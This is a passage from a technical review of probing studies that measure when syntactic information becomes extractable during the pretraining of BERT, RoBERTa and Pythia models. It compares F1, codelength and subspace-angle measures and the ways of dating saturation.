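The first three scales give curves of the same shape, although min-max turns it upside down. Compression gives a different shape because it divides by the codelength, so the same reduction in bits raises it more when the codelength is already short. Going from 100 bits to 90 raises compression by 0.4, while going from 50 to 40 raises it by 2. A compression curve can therefore appear to keep climbing when the codelength has almost stopped falling. Bits or the codelength ratio are safer for dating, with compression as an extra.

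The codelength ratio shows what pretraining added, but any error in the random model's codelength affects the whole curve. Each checkpoint's codelength should be divided by the step 0 codelength from the same run, averaged over several probe seeds.

### Floors and ceilings

None of these scales shows how much of a score the input gives away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes two reference points. The floor is what a simple part of the input already predicts, and the ceiling is what the full input can predict. Garg calls the gap between them the headroom, and measures the share of it that a probe recovers:

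$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg applied this to scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells. The probes recovered similar shares of the headroom in two datasets, 57% and 52%, even though they explained 81% of the variance in the first and 57% in the second. The simple inputs alone explained 60% and 13%. A score can also fall below its floor. A linear probe for the state of an Othello board reached 74% accuracy in a well-known study, while a classifier given only which player had placed each disc reached 80%.

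For English part-of-speech tags, a natural floor is the 86% accuracy that Pimentel and colleagues got from a table of each word's most common tag. With a ceiling of 100%, accuracies of 95% and 97% at two checkpoints correspond to 64% and 79% of the headroom. The true ceiling is lower because annotators make mistakes, and lower still for autoregressive models, whose vectors contain nothing about the words that follow. Using 100% can therefore only make the result too small. Where no single floor is obvious, Garg recommends several of increasing strength. For syntax, these could be the word alone, then the word with its neighbours. The untrained model's vectors are another useful comparison.

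Headroom helps compare tasks or languages, but it doesn't help determine when a change occurs during pretraining. If the probe data are the same at every checkpoint, the floor and ceiling are constant, so the formula only shifts and stretches the curve.

### Turning a curve into a date

A rule that works for any measure $m$ starts from the share of the total gain reached by step $t$,

$$g(t) = \frac{m(t)-m(0)}{m(T)-m(0)}$$

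where $T$ is the final step. The saturation date is then the first checkpoint from which $g$ stays between 0.95 and 1.05 until the end. The upper limit matters for measures that overshoot and then decline, because they are still changing. Requiring $g$ to stay in the band, instead of just entering it, prevents one lucky checkpoint from setting the date.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues use a share of the maximum score, which includes what the probe already scores at step 0. If F1 rises from 0.60 to 0.90, 95% of the maximum is 0.855, which is reached after only 85% of the gain, and 90% of the maximum is reached after only 70%. These numbers are realistic, since part-of-speech F1 in their study was already above 0.60 at step 0. The problem gets worse when comparing measures, because dating saturation by 95% of the maximum for F1 and 95% of the fall for codelength would make codelength appear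 to saturate later even if the two curves had the same shape.

The choice of scale also affects when the measurement saturates. In the example above, codelength has completed 83% of its fall by the second checkpoint, while compression has completed 67% of its rise. With a threshold of 80%, codelength would saturate at the second checkpoint and compression at the third.

When the curve is flat, the date is uncertain under any rule. Suppose $g$ rises from 0.94 at step 10,000 to 0.96 at step 100,000. The 95% date lies between those steps, and an error of one point can move it by a factor of ten. Reporting the dates for 90%, 95% and 99% shows how much the date depends on the threshold. Dates from runs of different lengths are not directly comparable, because a longer run changes $m(T)$ and can therefore change the date.

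If saturation is defined as the first checkpoint that is statistically indistinguishable from the last one, a noisier measure will saturate earlier. This definition avoids thresholds, but it would bias a comparison of accuracy with codelength, because the two may differ a good deal in how much they vary.

Any rule gives an interval, from the last checkpoint that fails it to the first that passes. With only the public MultiBERTs checkpoints, many of these intervals would run from step 0 to step 20,000.

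### Seeds and axes

Three kinds of randomness affect the date: the pretraining seed, the probe's seed and the sample of labelled data. Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap deals with the pretraining seed and the test data together. It resamples pretraining runs and test examples separately, each with replacement, and computes the average score. Repeating this thousands of times gives a confidence interval. Their proof covers scores that are averages over examples, such as accuracy and held-out loss, though they expect the method to work more widely. For codelength, resampling the labels afterwards isn't enough, because the probes were also trained on them. The data order and the probe seed need to vary too.

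To get an interval for a date, dating each run separately is better than dating the average curve. If codelength drops suddenly in every run but at different steps, the average shows a gradual decline that happened in none of them. The most useful quantity is the difference between the codelength and accuracy dates within each run, since both come from the same model.

Unstable runs need a separate rule. Van der Wal and colleagues flagged any run whose final accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the mean of its ten seeds. The rule flagged two runs of the 410-million-parameter model, the same two that had sudden spikes in training loss. It can't be used for the MultiBERTs checkpoints, because none of five values can be more than two standard deviations from their mean. Plotting all five curves is more informative for these checkpoints.

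The horizontal axis should normally be logarithmic, with step 0 drawn separately because it has no logarithm. Gjinika and colleagues used a linear axis of tokens, and most of the improvement came before the first labelled mark at 41 billion tokens. The first 1,000 steps take up less than 1% of the width of such an axis, but 58% of a logarithmic axis starting at step 1. However, the logarithmic axis shrinks the second half of training to 6% of the width, which makes a slow, steady improvement look like a sudden rise at the end. A small second plot with a linear axis guards against this misreading.

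### What to report

For each checkpoint and pretraining seed, a study should give:

- accuracy or F1 on held-out data;
- held-out loss in bits per label;
- total codelength in bits, with the number of labels and classes, so that readers can work out compression;
- the data cost and the probe cost separately;
- the same figures for a control task;
- the same figures for the randomly initialised model with that seed, measured with the same probe and data.

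The methods section should state the data order, block schedule, probe settings, treatment of layers and dating rule. The researcher should choose the dating rule before looking at the curves.

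## Results from masked language models

*Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein and colleagues) measured F1 and codelength at 58 points in BERT's pretraining and tracked the directions the probes used. It found that part-of-speech labels kept getting easier to extract after F1 had converged. An earlier paper, *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020), compared the same two measures on models pretrained on different amounts of text and found no clear difference between the two curves. These results could both be right because the studies differ in many ways.

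### Models and probes in Subspace Chronicles

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues started from the five MultiBERTs runs that have public checkpoints, with 29 checkpoints per run. To cover the steps before 20,000, they pretrained all five models again from the same initial weights, saving a checkpoint at step 10, then every 100 steps up to 1,000, and then every 1,000 steps. This added 29 early checkpoints per run, for a total of 290. Hugging Face hosts the new checkpoints as a collection called EarlyBERTs.

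The early checkpoints only approximate the early training of the official models. The MultiBERTs corpus isn't public, so Müller-Eberstein and colleagues assembled a similar one from public copies of Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a collection of about 11,000 books. To check the match, they trained up to step 40,000 and found that F1 and codelength followed the same path as in the official models. But the published curves switch from one set of models to the other at step 20,000, which complicates the claim about what happens just after step 10,000.

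Probing each of the 290 models on nine tasks required 2,610 probes. The two syntactic tasks are part-of-speech tagging, with 51 tags, and dependency labelling, with 36 relations. In dependency labelling, the probe must name each word's relation to its head without being told which word the head is. The other tasks are semantic tagging, named entities (such as people and organisations), coreference, topic, sentiment, question answering, and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

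Each probe is linear and takes a learned mixture of all the layers as input. Its codelength is computed with the variational code under a log-uniform prior, so it includes an arbitrary constant. The constant affects the codelength ratio, but it only shifts and stretches the curve, so it doesn't change the date at which the curve has completed a given share of its total fall.

Training time is a bigger concern. The probes trained for at most 30 passes over the data, or fewer if the loss on development data stopped falling, whereas Voita and Titov ran 200 passes. If probes train more slowly on some checkpoints than on others, part of the curve reflects training speed. Longer training would have taken a lot of computing time, though. Each probe took 10 to 60 minutes on one GPU, so the full set needed at least 435 hours, while pretraining the five models to step 40,000 took about 250.

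### F1 across two million steps

F1 rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 on most tasks and then grew slowly until the end of training. Part of speech and topic converged (passed 90% of their final F1) within about 10,000 steps, while dependency labels and coreference took until around step 100,000. F1 for named entities was still improving after that, and sentiment and natural language inference had a second, smaller rise. Question answering mostly stayed near its 50% baseline because a linear probe can't solve the task.

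Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022) probed checkpoints of XLM-R, a multilingual masked model, and found a similar order. The model performed well within each language early in pretraining, and it acquired lower-level linguistic skills before more complex ones.

The steep phase may have ended at 10,000 steps partly because of the training schedule. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, rose over the first 10,000 steps and then fell, so it peaked just as the steep phase ended. A different warm-up might have changed when the phase ended. The model's pretraining loss started to fall after only 100 steps, while the probes began to improve after about 1,000.

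At step 0, F1 was already above 60% for part of speech and coreference. This makes 90% of the final score a fairly lenient threshold for convergence, and F1 could still be rising after reaching it.

### Codelength after F1 has converged

The codelength ratio went through the same phases, with most of the fall between steps 1,000 and 10,000. For part of speech, it kept falling after that, although F1 had already converged. Codelength also fell for coreference, question answering and natural language inference, where F1 improved little. On these tasks, the probes gave more probability to the correct labels, or needed fewer bits for their weights, without classifying many more examples correctly.

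The paper plots these results without giving the values. Its only statement about their size is that most tasks come close to 90% of their final codelength and F1 within 10,000 to 100,000 steps. Since codelength falls during training, this presumably means 90% of the total reduction, which would leave about a tenth of the reduction for the remaining 1.9 million steps. The range is the same for both measures, so it doesn't support a general claim that codelength saturates later than F1. The evidence for a delay is specific to part of speech and comes from comparing the shapes of two curves.

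### Late gains in nouns and clauses

To find out what the models were still learning, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues computed F1 separately for groups of labels. F1 for most parts of speech barely changed after step 10,000, but it kept improving for nouns. Among named entities, it also rose late for people, organisations, products and events, but not for times or numbers. They suggest that this is because new names and nouns keep appearing in the training text, while determiners and pronouns form small closed sets that a model soon learns completely.

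This could also explain why codelength and F1 diverge for part of speech. Macro-F1 weights all 51 tags equally, and only four of them are noun tags. If F1 on all four rose by 2 points, macro-F1 would rise by only 0.16 points. Codelength adds up the bits for every label in the corpus, and nouns are among the most common words. The probes also label pieces of words, so a rare name that the tokeniser splits into four pieces counts four times. Better noun tagging would therefore shorten the code noticeably but barely change macro-F1.

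The two measures could then have diverged only because they weight the labels differently, even if codelength were no better than F1 at measuring ease of extraction. Plain accuracy at the same checkpoints, which the paper doesn't report, would help separate these explanations because it weights common labels the same way codelength does. The model may also have learned mostly vocabulary in this period, such as which unfamiliar words are names, with little change in how it encodes grammatical categories.

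The late changes in dependency labels look more like changes in syntax. Functional relations, such as the one between a determiner and its noun, converged early. Clausal relations, which connect whole clauses to the rest of the sentence, converged last, towards step 100,000. Modifier relations began to improve faster around then, and nominal relations also kept improving. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suggest that the model was learning to combine syntax it had already learned with context from further away in the text. The main support for this hypothesis is that sentiment analysis and natural language inference improved at about the same time.

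Part-of-speech probes trained on newswire, broadcast news and magazines were also tested on conversations and web text, and dependency probes were tested on tweets. Scores on the unfamiliar text were generally lower, but the steep phase came at the same time, and there was no later period in which only these scores improved.

### Measuring how far the directions turn

To detect the changes of direction that an F1 curve misses, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared the probes themselves. A linear probe for $c$ labels is a matrix with one column of 768 numbers per label, and the columns together span a subspace, the part of the vector space that the probe reads. To compare probes $A$ and $B$, one first replaces the columns of each with an orthonormal basis, a set of perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same subspace. If the matrices $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ hold these bases, the angles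 between the subspaces are

$$\text{SSA}(A,B) = \arccos\left(\text{singular values of } Q_A^{\top} Q_B\right)$$

The bases don't preserve the scale of the columns, so doubling a probe's weights doesn't change the angles. For example, suppose the vectors have three coordinates, and probe A uses the first and second while probe B uses the first and third. The singular values are 1 and 0, so the angles are 0° for the direction they share and 90° for the other.

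The formula gives one angle per dimension of the smaller subspace, but the paper plots a single number for each task and doesn't explain how it combines the angles. If the number is an average, the example above would give 45°, and so would a pair of probes whose directions had all turned by 45°.

The subspaces changed a great deal between neighbouring checkpoints after the first 100 steps and less from then until step 1,000. During the steep phase, they turned by about 45° per interval. By the end of training, the angle had fallen to 5–20°. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that subspaces keep shifting throughout pretraining, even where F1 is flat.

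However, neighbouring checkpoints are 100 steps apart before step 1,000, 1,000 steps apart in the steep phase, and 100,000 steps apart at the end. The directions may therefore seem to change little before step 1,000 partly because the intervals are short. Late in training, the intervals are so long that the slowdown is clearly much larger than the angles alone suggest. A turn of 20° over 100,000 steps is more than 200 times slower than one of 45° over 1,000 steps, although this comparison is rough because directions can turn back and no angle can exceed 90°.

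The angle between two probes trained separately on the same checkpoint is also not reported. Such probes could differ slightly because the data rarely determine every direction precisely, and this may account for some of the final 5° to 20°. Measuring this baseline would take little compute, and without it, it is hard to say whether the encoding of syntax was still changing at the end.

At the same training step, the subspaces of models trained from different seeds were always more than 80° apart. Unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the models had almost no directions in common. They could still have organised parts of speech identically, because nothing in training links a given coordinate in one model to the same coordinate in another. The official and reproduced models had the same initial weights but slightly different data, and their subspaces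 were about 60° apart. The initial weights evidently influence the directions more than small differences in the text do.

The same measure can compare tasks within one checkpoint. The subspaces for part of speech and dependency labels overlapped heavily, and coreference was initially close to both. The overlap between related tasks was strongest from about step 10,000 to step 100,000 and then weakened, which Müller-Eberstein and colleagues interpret as specialisation. But the pattern was already present at step 0, before training, so some of the overlap must come from the labels themselves, since a word's identity helps to predict both its part of speech and its dependency relation.

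### Movement between layers

The learned mixture of layers shows which layers the probes rely on. At step 0, the dependency probe used both the word embeddings and the random mixing of context in later layers, while each of the other probes relied on one or the other. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the centre of gravity for every task moved into the lower half of the model. It rose again during the steep phase, and the centres for different tasks then moved apart until about step 500,000. The syntactic tasks settled around the middle layers, topic moved lower, and sentiment and natural language inference moved higher.

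Earlier work on the fully trained BERT had described its layers as a pipeline that handles syntax before meaning. This study suggests that the pipeline forms late in pretraining, since the tasks were still separating across layers long after part-of-speech F1 had converged. Each task's centre of gravity varied little between seeds, so the tasks drew on similar depths in each model even though the models' directions were unrelated. However, the centre of gravity is only a summary. The part-of-speech and dependency probes still gave weight to a wide range of layers at the end of pretraining, and a layer with longer vectors can contribute as much as another layer despite having a smaller weight.

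### The fine-tuning check

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also fine-tuned five checkpoints, from steps 0, 1,000, 5,000, 20,000 and 2 million. Fine-tuning continues to train all of the model's weights on the labelled task, so the result depends on how good a starting point the checkpoint is. On most tasks, the largest gains again came between steps 1,000 and 20,000. Fine-tuning from step 20,000 brought most scores to 90 to 95% of the best, but fine-tuning from step 5,000 did not.

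A model fine-tuned from random weights did as well on part of speech as one fine-tuned from the last checkpoint, so pretraining made no difference to the outcome. Dependency labelling, however, improved substantially up to the last checkpoint. Unlike the probing results, this improvement can't be a side effect of using a frozen model and a linear classifier. It is also consistent with the late gains in clausal and modifier relations. Dependency labelling therefore gives better evidence than part of speech that pretraining continues to improve syntax after the early plateau.

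### The MiniBERTas

Zhang and colleagues probed the MiniBERTas, 12 RoBERTa models pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words, with three for each amount. They also probed the standard RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, and three untrained copies. These are separate models rather than checkpoints of a single run, so the curves show the effect of more pretraining text, not more training steps.

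They trained MLP probes on ten tasks, three of them syntactic: part of speech, dependency labels and constituent labels (phrase types). They rescaled each score so that the worst model, usually an untrained one, scored 0 and the best scored 1. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores, with the number of pretraining words on a logarithmic axis. About 10 million words were enough for 90% of the improvement in F1 on the syntactic tasks. The semantic tasks needed more, and were still improving slightly after 100 million words.

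The MiniBERTas' codelengths were computed using the online code with Voita and Titov's data blocks. The probe gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each label instead of choosing among all the labels at once, so the uniform code takes one bit per answer. The codelengths can therefore be compared across the MiniBERTas but not with Voita and Titov's. Most of the reduction in codelength came with fewer than 100 million words of pretraining text, and the syntactic tasks needed even less.

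The overall curves for F1 and codelength showed no obvious difference, although Zhang and colleagues had expected codelength to improve later. Earlier work on the same models had found that RoBERTa needs far more text to prefer linguistic features when generalising than to encode them, and they thought that ease of extraction might develop as slowly as that preference.

They also divided codelength into data cost and probe cost, which helps explain the similarity. On most tasks, the data cost varied much more between models than the probe cost did, so codelength measured nearly the same thing as an ordinary probe's loss.

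The probe's codelength changed less predictably. It was generally shortest for the untrained models, where the probe learned so little from the vectors that its weights contained almost no information about the labels. On many tasks it was longer for models pretrained on some text, then began to fall once they had seen enough. Zhang and colleagues suggest that extensive pretraining may make the information more regular, but the fall didn't occur on every task, and they consider the evidence too weak for a conclusion about ease of extraction. They also note that the probe's codelength isn't meaningful in isolation, because the method is designed to minimise the total codelength.

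A short probe codelength can mean either that the labels are easy to extract or that the probe has hardly learned anything. In checkpoint studies too, the probe codelength can therefore rise early in pretraining while the labels become easier to extract, as long as the data codelength falls by more.

### More steps or more text

The two studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the comparison between F1 and codelength.

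| | Müller-Eberstein and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changes along the curve | Training steps | Words of pretraining text |
| Points on the curve, including untrained | 58 | 6 |
| Models per point | 5 | 3, but only 1 at 30 billion words |
| Probe | Linear | MLP |
| Code | Variational | Online |
| Scale for F1 | Share of the final score | 0 for the worst model, 1 for the best |

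The MiniBERTas are too widely spaced to reveal a small delay. Each amount of text is at least ten times the one before, so if codelength needed twice as much text as F1 to saturate, both would probably level off between the same two points. The apparent finer detail in the fitted curves comes from their assumed S-shape. MLP probes may also have hidden some late improvement that linear probes would have shown. On the other hand, the rescaling subtracts the untrained baseline from both measures, so the comparison is fairer than one based on a share of the final F1.

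Results reported by number of training words can't be converted into training steps. Each MiniBERTa trained until its loss on held-out text stopped improving, so the models with little text could have seen it many times. A result of 90% at 10 million words therefore means that a model can eventually reach 90% with that much text, but not necessarily after reading it once. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' models had processed about 133 million word pieces by step 10,000, which is 0.5% of training and roughly where part-of-speech F1 converged.

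The MiniBERTas also differed in their pretraining settings. For each amount of text, the developers ran pretraining 10 or 25 times with different settings and kept the three models that predicted held-out text best. Some of the differences between the groups could come from those settings. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier study of T5 kept the total number of training tokens fixed while varying the amount of distinct text. In that study, models trained on about 500 million words and on 34 billion words had similar results on language-understanding tasks. That would make the number of steps more important than the amount of new text, at least above some minimum.

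Checkpoints from one run can show when a change happened, but early in training they can't separate the effect of more steps from the effect of more text, because every step brings new sentences. The two can be separated later, once the text starts to repeat. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' reconstructed corpus has 109 million sentence pairs, and each step uses 256, so one pass takes about 426,000 steps. If the original corpus was about the same size, the models saw almost no new text in the last three quarters of training, and any improvement in codelength or dependency F1 during that period would have come from repeated text.

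Müller-Eberstein and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. They kept the probes linear so that the subspaces would be comparable, but linear probes could miss information that takes more complex processing to extract. Their evidence is correlational, because a probe shows what can be predicted from the vectors, not whether the model uses it. They recommend intervening in training to test the relationship for a particular task. They also studied only one architecture. When they tried larger autoregressive models, performance had already converged at the earliest available checkpoint, but van der Wal and colleagues have since applied the method to Pythia.

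## Results from autoregressive models

Two studies measured codelength across checkpoints of the Pythia models, which predict the next word. Van der Wal and colleagues applied the probes from the BERT research to fifty pretraining runs, and Gjinika and colleagues tested whether three models represent grammatical errors. In both studies, most of the improvement in codelength came within the first 15% of pretraining, so these results support late consolidation less than the BERT results do.

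### Fifty pretraining runs

PolyPythias contains ten runs at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Five of the runs come from the original Pythia suite, and van der Wal and colleagues trained the other 45. Every run used about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of English text. The seed determined the initial weights and how documents were packed into batches, so the spread between runs reflects both.

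The probes follow an earlier design by Müller-Eberstein, a coauthor of the paper. They are linear, take a learned mixture of all the layers as input, and use the variational code. They cover seven of the original nine tasks, leaving out question answering and natural language inference.

### F1 and codelength level off together

On part of speech, dependency labels and most other tasks, F1 and the codelength ratio both began to improve around step 1,000 and levelled off around step 10,000, after 21 billion tokens and 7% of the training steps. Van der Wal and colleagues report no further fall in codelength after F1 levelled off. In BERT, by contrast, codelength for part of speech kept falling.

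This is weak evidence that nothing happened later. The results for each task appear only as curves on a logarithmic axis, averaged over seeds, and the dates are read from those curves by eye, so a slow fall of a few per cent would be easy to miss. Gaps between checkpoints may also hide later changes. For their downstream benchmarks, the team used only some of the saved checkpoints, with none between steps 3,000 and 13,000, and they don't say whether the probes had the same gaps. If they did, codelength could have saturated several thousand steps after F1 without the curves showing it.

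In the paper's summary, one heading places most improvements between steps 10,000 and 100,000, but the text below it places most learning between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The paper's description of the probing curves supports the earlier range.

In the BERT runs, F1 stopped rising steeply at step 10,000, just as the learning rate peaked, so the end of warm-up might have caused the plateau. The Pythia runs make this explanation less likely, because their learning rate peaks around step 2,000 but F1 and codelength kept improving until about step 10,000. However, the two suites also differ in training objective and in the amount of text per step.

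Subspace angles between neighbouring checkpoints rose until step 1,000, stayed high until step 10,000, and then fell to about 20° by the end of training. The early rise is hard to interpret because the saved checkpoints get further apart during that period, but the later fall is easier to trust because Pythia's checkpoints are evenly spaced after step 1,000. The angles also roughly followed the learning rate, which would be expected if smaller weight updates rotate the subspaces less.

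Some of the final 20° is probably noise from training the probes. Directions in BERT turned by 5–20° over its last 100,000-step intervals, and Pythia's intervals are far shorter, even allowing for its larger batches.

### What changes with model size

Larger models had higher F1 on both syntactic and semantic tasks. Size affected the codelength ratio mainly on semantic tasks such as named entities and sentiment, where models above 100 million parameters ended 5 to 10 percentage points lower. On part of speech and dependency labels, all five sizes ended at similar ratios.

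Syntax may still be easier to extract from larger models, because each model's ratio is relative to its own untrained version, and that baseline may improve with size. The smallest model has 128 numbers per vector and the largest has 1,024, so a linear probe can probably tell more words apart in the larger model even before training. Suppose codelength falls from 200 to 80 kbits in a small model and from 150 to 60 kbits in a large one. Both ratios are 40%, but encoding the labels takes 25% fewer bits with the large model. The paper doesn't report codelengths in bits, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

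The curves had very similar shapes across model sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues joined the curves for all seven tasks and correlated them between sizes. The average correlation was 0.99 for F1, 0.98 for the codelength ratio and 0.94 for subspace angles. They conclude that small models are a good guide to larger ones. But any two sets of curves that rise between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and then stay flat will correlate strongly, even if their small later movements differ. The smallest models did differ late in training, when their F1 and codelength could get worse again, most clearly at 14 million parameters.

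Extrapolating beyond 410 million parameters is riskier still. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used probes to test whether models track which items in a prompt belong together. Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters finished at or barely above the baseline, while those with at least a billion reached 65–71% accuracy. The task isn't syntactic, but it shows that probe accuracy can stay flat during training in a small model and rise in a larger one.

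### Outlier runs

Van der Wal and colleagues examined how the two 410-million-parameter runs with loss spikes and low final accuracy (seeds 3 and 4) differed internally from the rest. They calculated statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as average size and variance, and fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics, which assigns each checkpoint to one of five states. Normal runs passed through the states in a fixed order. Seeds 3 and 4 entered one state too early, skipped the next, and later fell back to earlier states.

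The unusual sequence began long before benchmark accuracy dropped, but it is of little use as an early warning because predicting the final scores required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

Codelength was not used to find these runs. The published curves show only the mean and spread over seeds, so it isn't clear whether syntax became harder to extract when training went wrong. Anyone could test this with the public checkpoints, and the test would be useful because a measure of consolidation should change when a model loses abilities.

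### Grammatical errors in three Pythia models

Gjinika and colleagues probed one run each of the original Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. In four of their five tasks, the probe classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. These sentences come from BLiMP, a benchmark of English sentence pairs in which one sentence is correct and the other contains an error. In the fifth task, the probe separates jokes from news headlines and Wikipedia text.

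| Task | Sentences | Correct or humorous | Incorrect or not humorous | Highest compression, last layer of the 70M model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causative | 2,000 | Chad slows the cart. | Chad disappears the cart. | 2.9 |
| Coordinate structures | 4,000 | What paintings has Melissa looked like and Erin revealed? | The same question with "paintings" moved to after "looked like" | 4.8 |
| Passive | 4,000 | Deborah isn't disturbed by this hospital. | Deborah isn't laughed by this hospital. | 4.4 |
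| Mix (four kinds of agreement error) | 4,000 | That teacher tours the hills. | That teacher tour the hills. | 1.5 |
| Humour | 4,000 | Is it OK to use my AM radio after noon? | A news headline about possible British sanctions against the Maldives | 7.5 |

Gjinika and colleagues trained a separate series of probes for every layer at every checkpoint and calculated codelength with the online code. Each probe takes the average of all the token vectors in a sentence as input and has two hidden layers, each a quarter as wide as the input.

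The high compression for humour is weak evidence that the models understand jokes, because jokes and headlines differ in style and vocabulary. Causative and Passive have a similar weakness, since a probe can do well by learning which verbs take an object or allow a passive, without representing anything else about the sentence. The study doesn't include a control task, which would have helped to measure how much this contributes.

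### Similar accuracy, different compression

The study's clearest contrast is between layers of the final 160-million-parameter model. Compression on coordinate structures ranged from 2.1 to 10 across layers, with an average accuracy of 97.55%. For 4,000 sentences and two labels, this range corresponds to codelengths from about 1,900 bits down to 400.

The accuracies may have differed more between layers than the paper suggests. Gjinika and colleagues give their standard deviation as 0.02. If this meant percentage points, the layers would typically differ by less than one sentence in 4,000. It is more likely a proportion, equal to 2 percentage points. Some layers could then have had several times as many errors as others, and accuracy would have distinguished them to some extent.

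Early in training, at step 512, the last layer of the same model had already reached 95.25% accuracy, but its compression was only 3.77. Gjinika and colleagues take this to mean that the representation did not yet fully contain the concept.

The gap looks smaller in bits. Compression of 3.77 corresponds to about 1,060 bits, while the layers just below the last one reached compression of up to 9, or about 440 bits. If the last layer had later matched them, its saving over the uniform code at step 512 would already have been 83% of its total saving. The untrained model would also have provided some of that saving, so the share due to pretraining isn't known.

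Most of the improvement in compression came before 41 billion tokens, or roughly step 20,000, with no notable change afterward. Codelength may well have saturated after accuracy, which was already high at step 512, but both improved most in the first 14% of training. The paper reports accuracy for only one early checkpoint, which is too few to properly compare when the two saturated.

### Why the mixed task stays flat

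On the Mix task, compression stayed below 2 in all three models and did not visibly improve during training. Gjinika and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recognising four kinds of error at once. Averaging the token vectors may be just as important. In "That teacher tour the hills", the error is the mismatch between "teacher" and "tour", which averaging can obscure. In the Passive task, the word "laughed" is enough to reveal the error.

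Results from a larger model are consistent with this. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* includes a linear probe on OLMo-2 1B, also using averaged vectors, for grammatical errors such as swapped words, wrong agreement and misplaced auxiliaries. Mean accuracy across the layers first passed 70% at step 6,000 and was only 77% at step 36,000, whereas probes for emotional or morally loaded words reached 96–98%. The paper does not establish whether the model or the averaging causes the grammar probe's lower ceiling.

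The flat Mix curve therefore doesn't show that Pythia failed to learn agreement. A better test would probe the vector of the word where the error becomes apparent, such as "tour", because in an autoregressive model that vector reflects the words before it.

### The late decline in the last layer

In the two smaller models, last-layer compression fell on every task except Mix after about 150 to 180 billion tokens (steps 72,000 to 86,000). It stayed mostly stable in the 410-million-parameter model. Gjinika and colleagues suggest that the last layer specialises in masked language modelling and loses linguistic information not needed for it.

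Pythia models are trained on next-word prediction rather than masked language modelling, but the idea also makes sense for them. The output layer takes the last layer's vectors directly as input, so training might gradually remove information from those vectors that doesn't help predict the next word. In that case, prediction should keep improving while compression falls.

*Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) measured how well Pythia checkpoints predict 50,000 tokens from the Pile. In models of up to 410 million parameters, the loss rose again late in training. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 79.6% to 73.4% between the best and final checkpoints of the 160-million-parameter model. Any loss of syntactic information in the last layer evidently did not come with better predictions.

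Godey and colleagues trace the problem to the output layer. This layer multiplies a vector by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the rank of that matrix can't exceed the length of the vector. When they trained output layers of limited rank on top of frozen models, predictions became noticeably worse below a rank of about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. The vector has 512 numbers in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, 768 in the 160-million-parameter model, and 1,024 in the 410-million-parameter model.

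In the smaller models, the singular values of the output matrix became more even during training, until a few large ones suddenly dominated. At about the same time, the last layer's vectors came to point in nearly the same direction, a condition called anisotropy. Among the Pythia models, only those with 160 million parameters or fewer had a strongly anisotropic last layer. Compression also declined in models in this size range.

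Bunching could lengthen the code without removing any information. Suppose correct sentences have the vector (100, 1) and incorrect ones (100, −1). The vectors are only about 1° apart, but the second number still determines the label, so a linear probe with unrestricted weights can separate them perfectly. A probe with a fixed learning rate and few examples may take much longer to learn to do so, because the large first number dominates its input. Subtracting the average vector and rescaling would make the task easy again.

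This explanation fits the timing and the model sizes, but the evidence is a correlation, and the explanation has two weak points. First, the 410-million-parameter model's last-layer compression held up even though its loss also rose late in training. Second, most layers of most models are somewhat anisotropic, including the middle layers, which generally gave the best compression in Gjinika and colleagues' study.

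Other research suggests that small models will change late in training, whatever the mechanism. Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) found in *Tending Towards Stability* that layers in small Pythia models reach their final state only towards the end of training, while more of the later layers in large models converge early. In *Gradient Bottleneck*, Godey and Artzi describe a controlled set of 2-billion-parameter models for studying how a low-rank output layer compresses the training signal during backpropagation. Probing models that differ only in their output layers would be a more direct test than comparing Pythia sizes.

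An easier first step is to repeat the last-layer probes after centring and rescaling the vectors at every checkpoint. If the decline disappears, the syntactic information was still there but in a form that was harder for the probes to extract. If the decline remains, the last layer probably lost some of that information. Probing the other nine PolyPythias runs of each size would show whether the decline always comes at the same point.

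Either way, the layers below the last one in the 160-million-parameter model showed no such drop. Someone dating changes in syntactic knowledge from the last layer alone could therefore conclude that a model was losing its syntax when most of its layers still encoded it. The larger model also declined slightly on the Passive task in its middle and upper layers.

### Comparing the two studies

| | Van der Wal and colleagues | Gjinika and colleagues |
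|---|---|---|
| Runs | 50, ten per size | 3, one per size |
| What the probe labels | Tokens | Whole sentences |
| Vectors | One per token, mixed across layers | Average over the sentence, one layer at a time |
| Probe | Linear | Two hidden layers |
| Code and scale | Variational, codelength ratio | Online, compression |
| Most improvement complete | Around step 10,000 | Before about step 20,000 |
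| Late decline | Mainly in the smallest models | Last layer at 70M and 160M |

The dates in the table are compatible but refer to different events. One comes from naming the category or relation of individual words, and the other comes from judging whether a sentence contains an error.

The late declines are not directly comparable either, because a mixture of layers can hide a decline in the last layer. This makes the decline that van der Wal and colleagues saw in their smallest models more notable.

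The amount of labelled data also matters. With a few thousand labels, much of the codelength comes from when the probe has seen very few examples, so the results of Gjinika and colleagues depend heavily on how quickly a probe learns. In a large treebank, errors that remain after plenty of training make up more of the total. Compression and codelength are also on different scales, so a fall in compression from 8 to 6 looks large but adds only about 170 bits to the codelength for 4,000 sentences.

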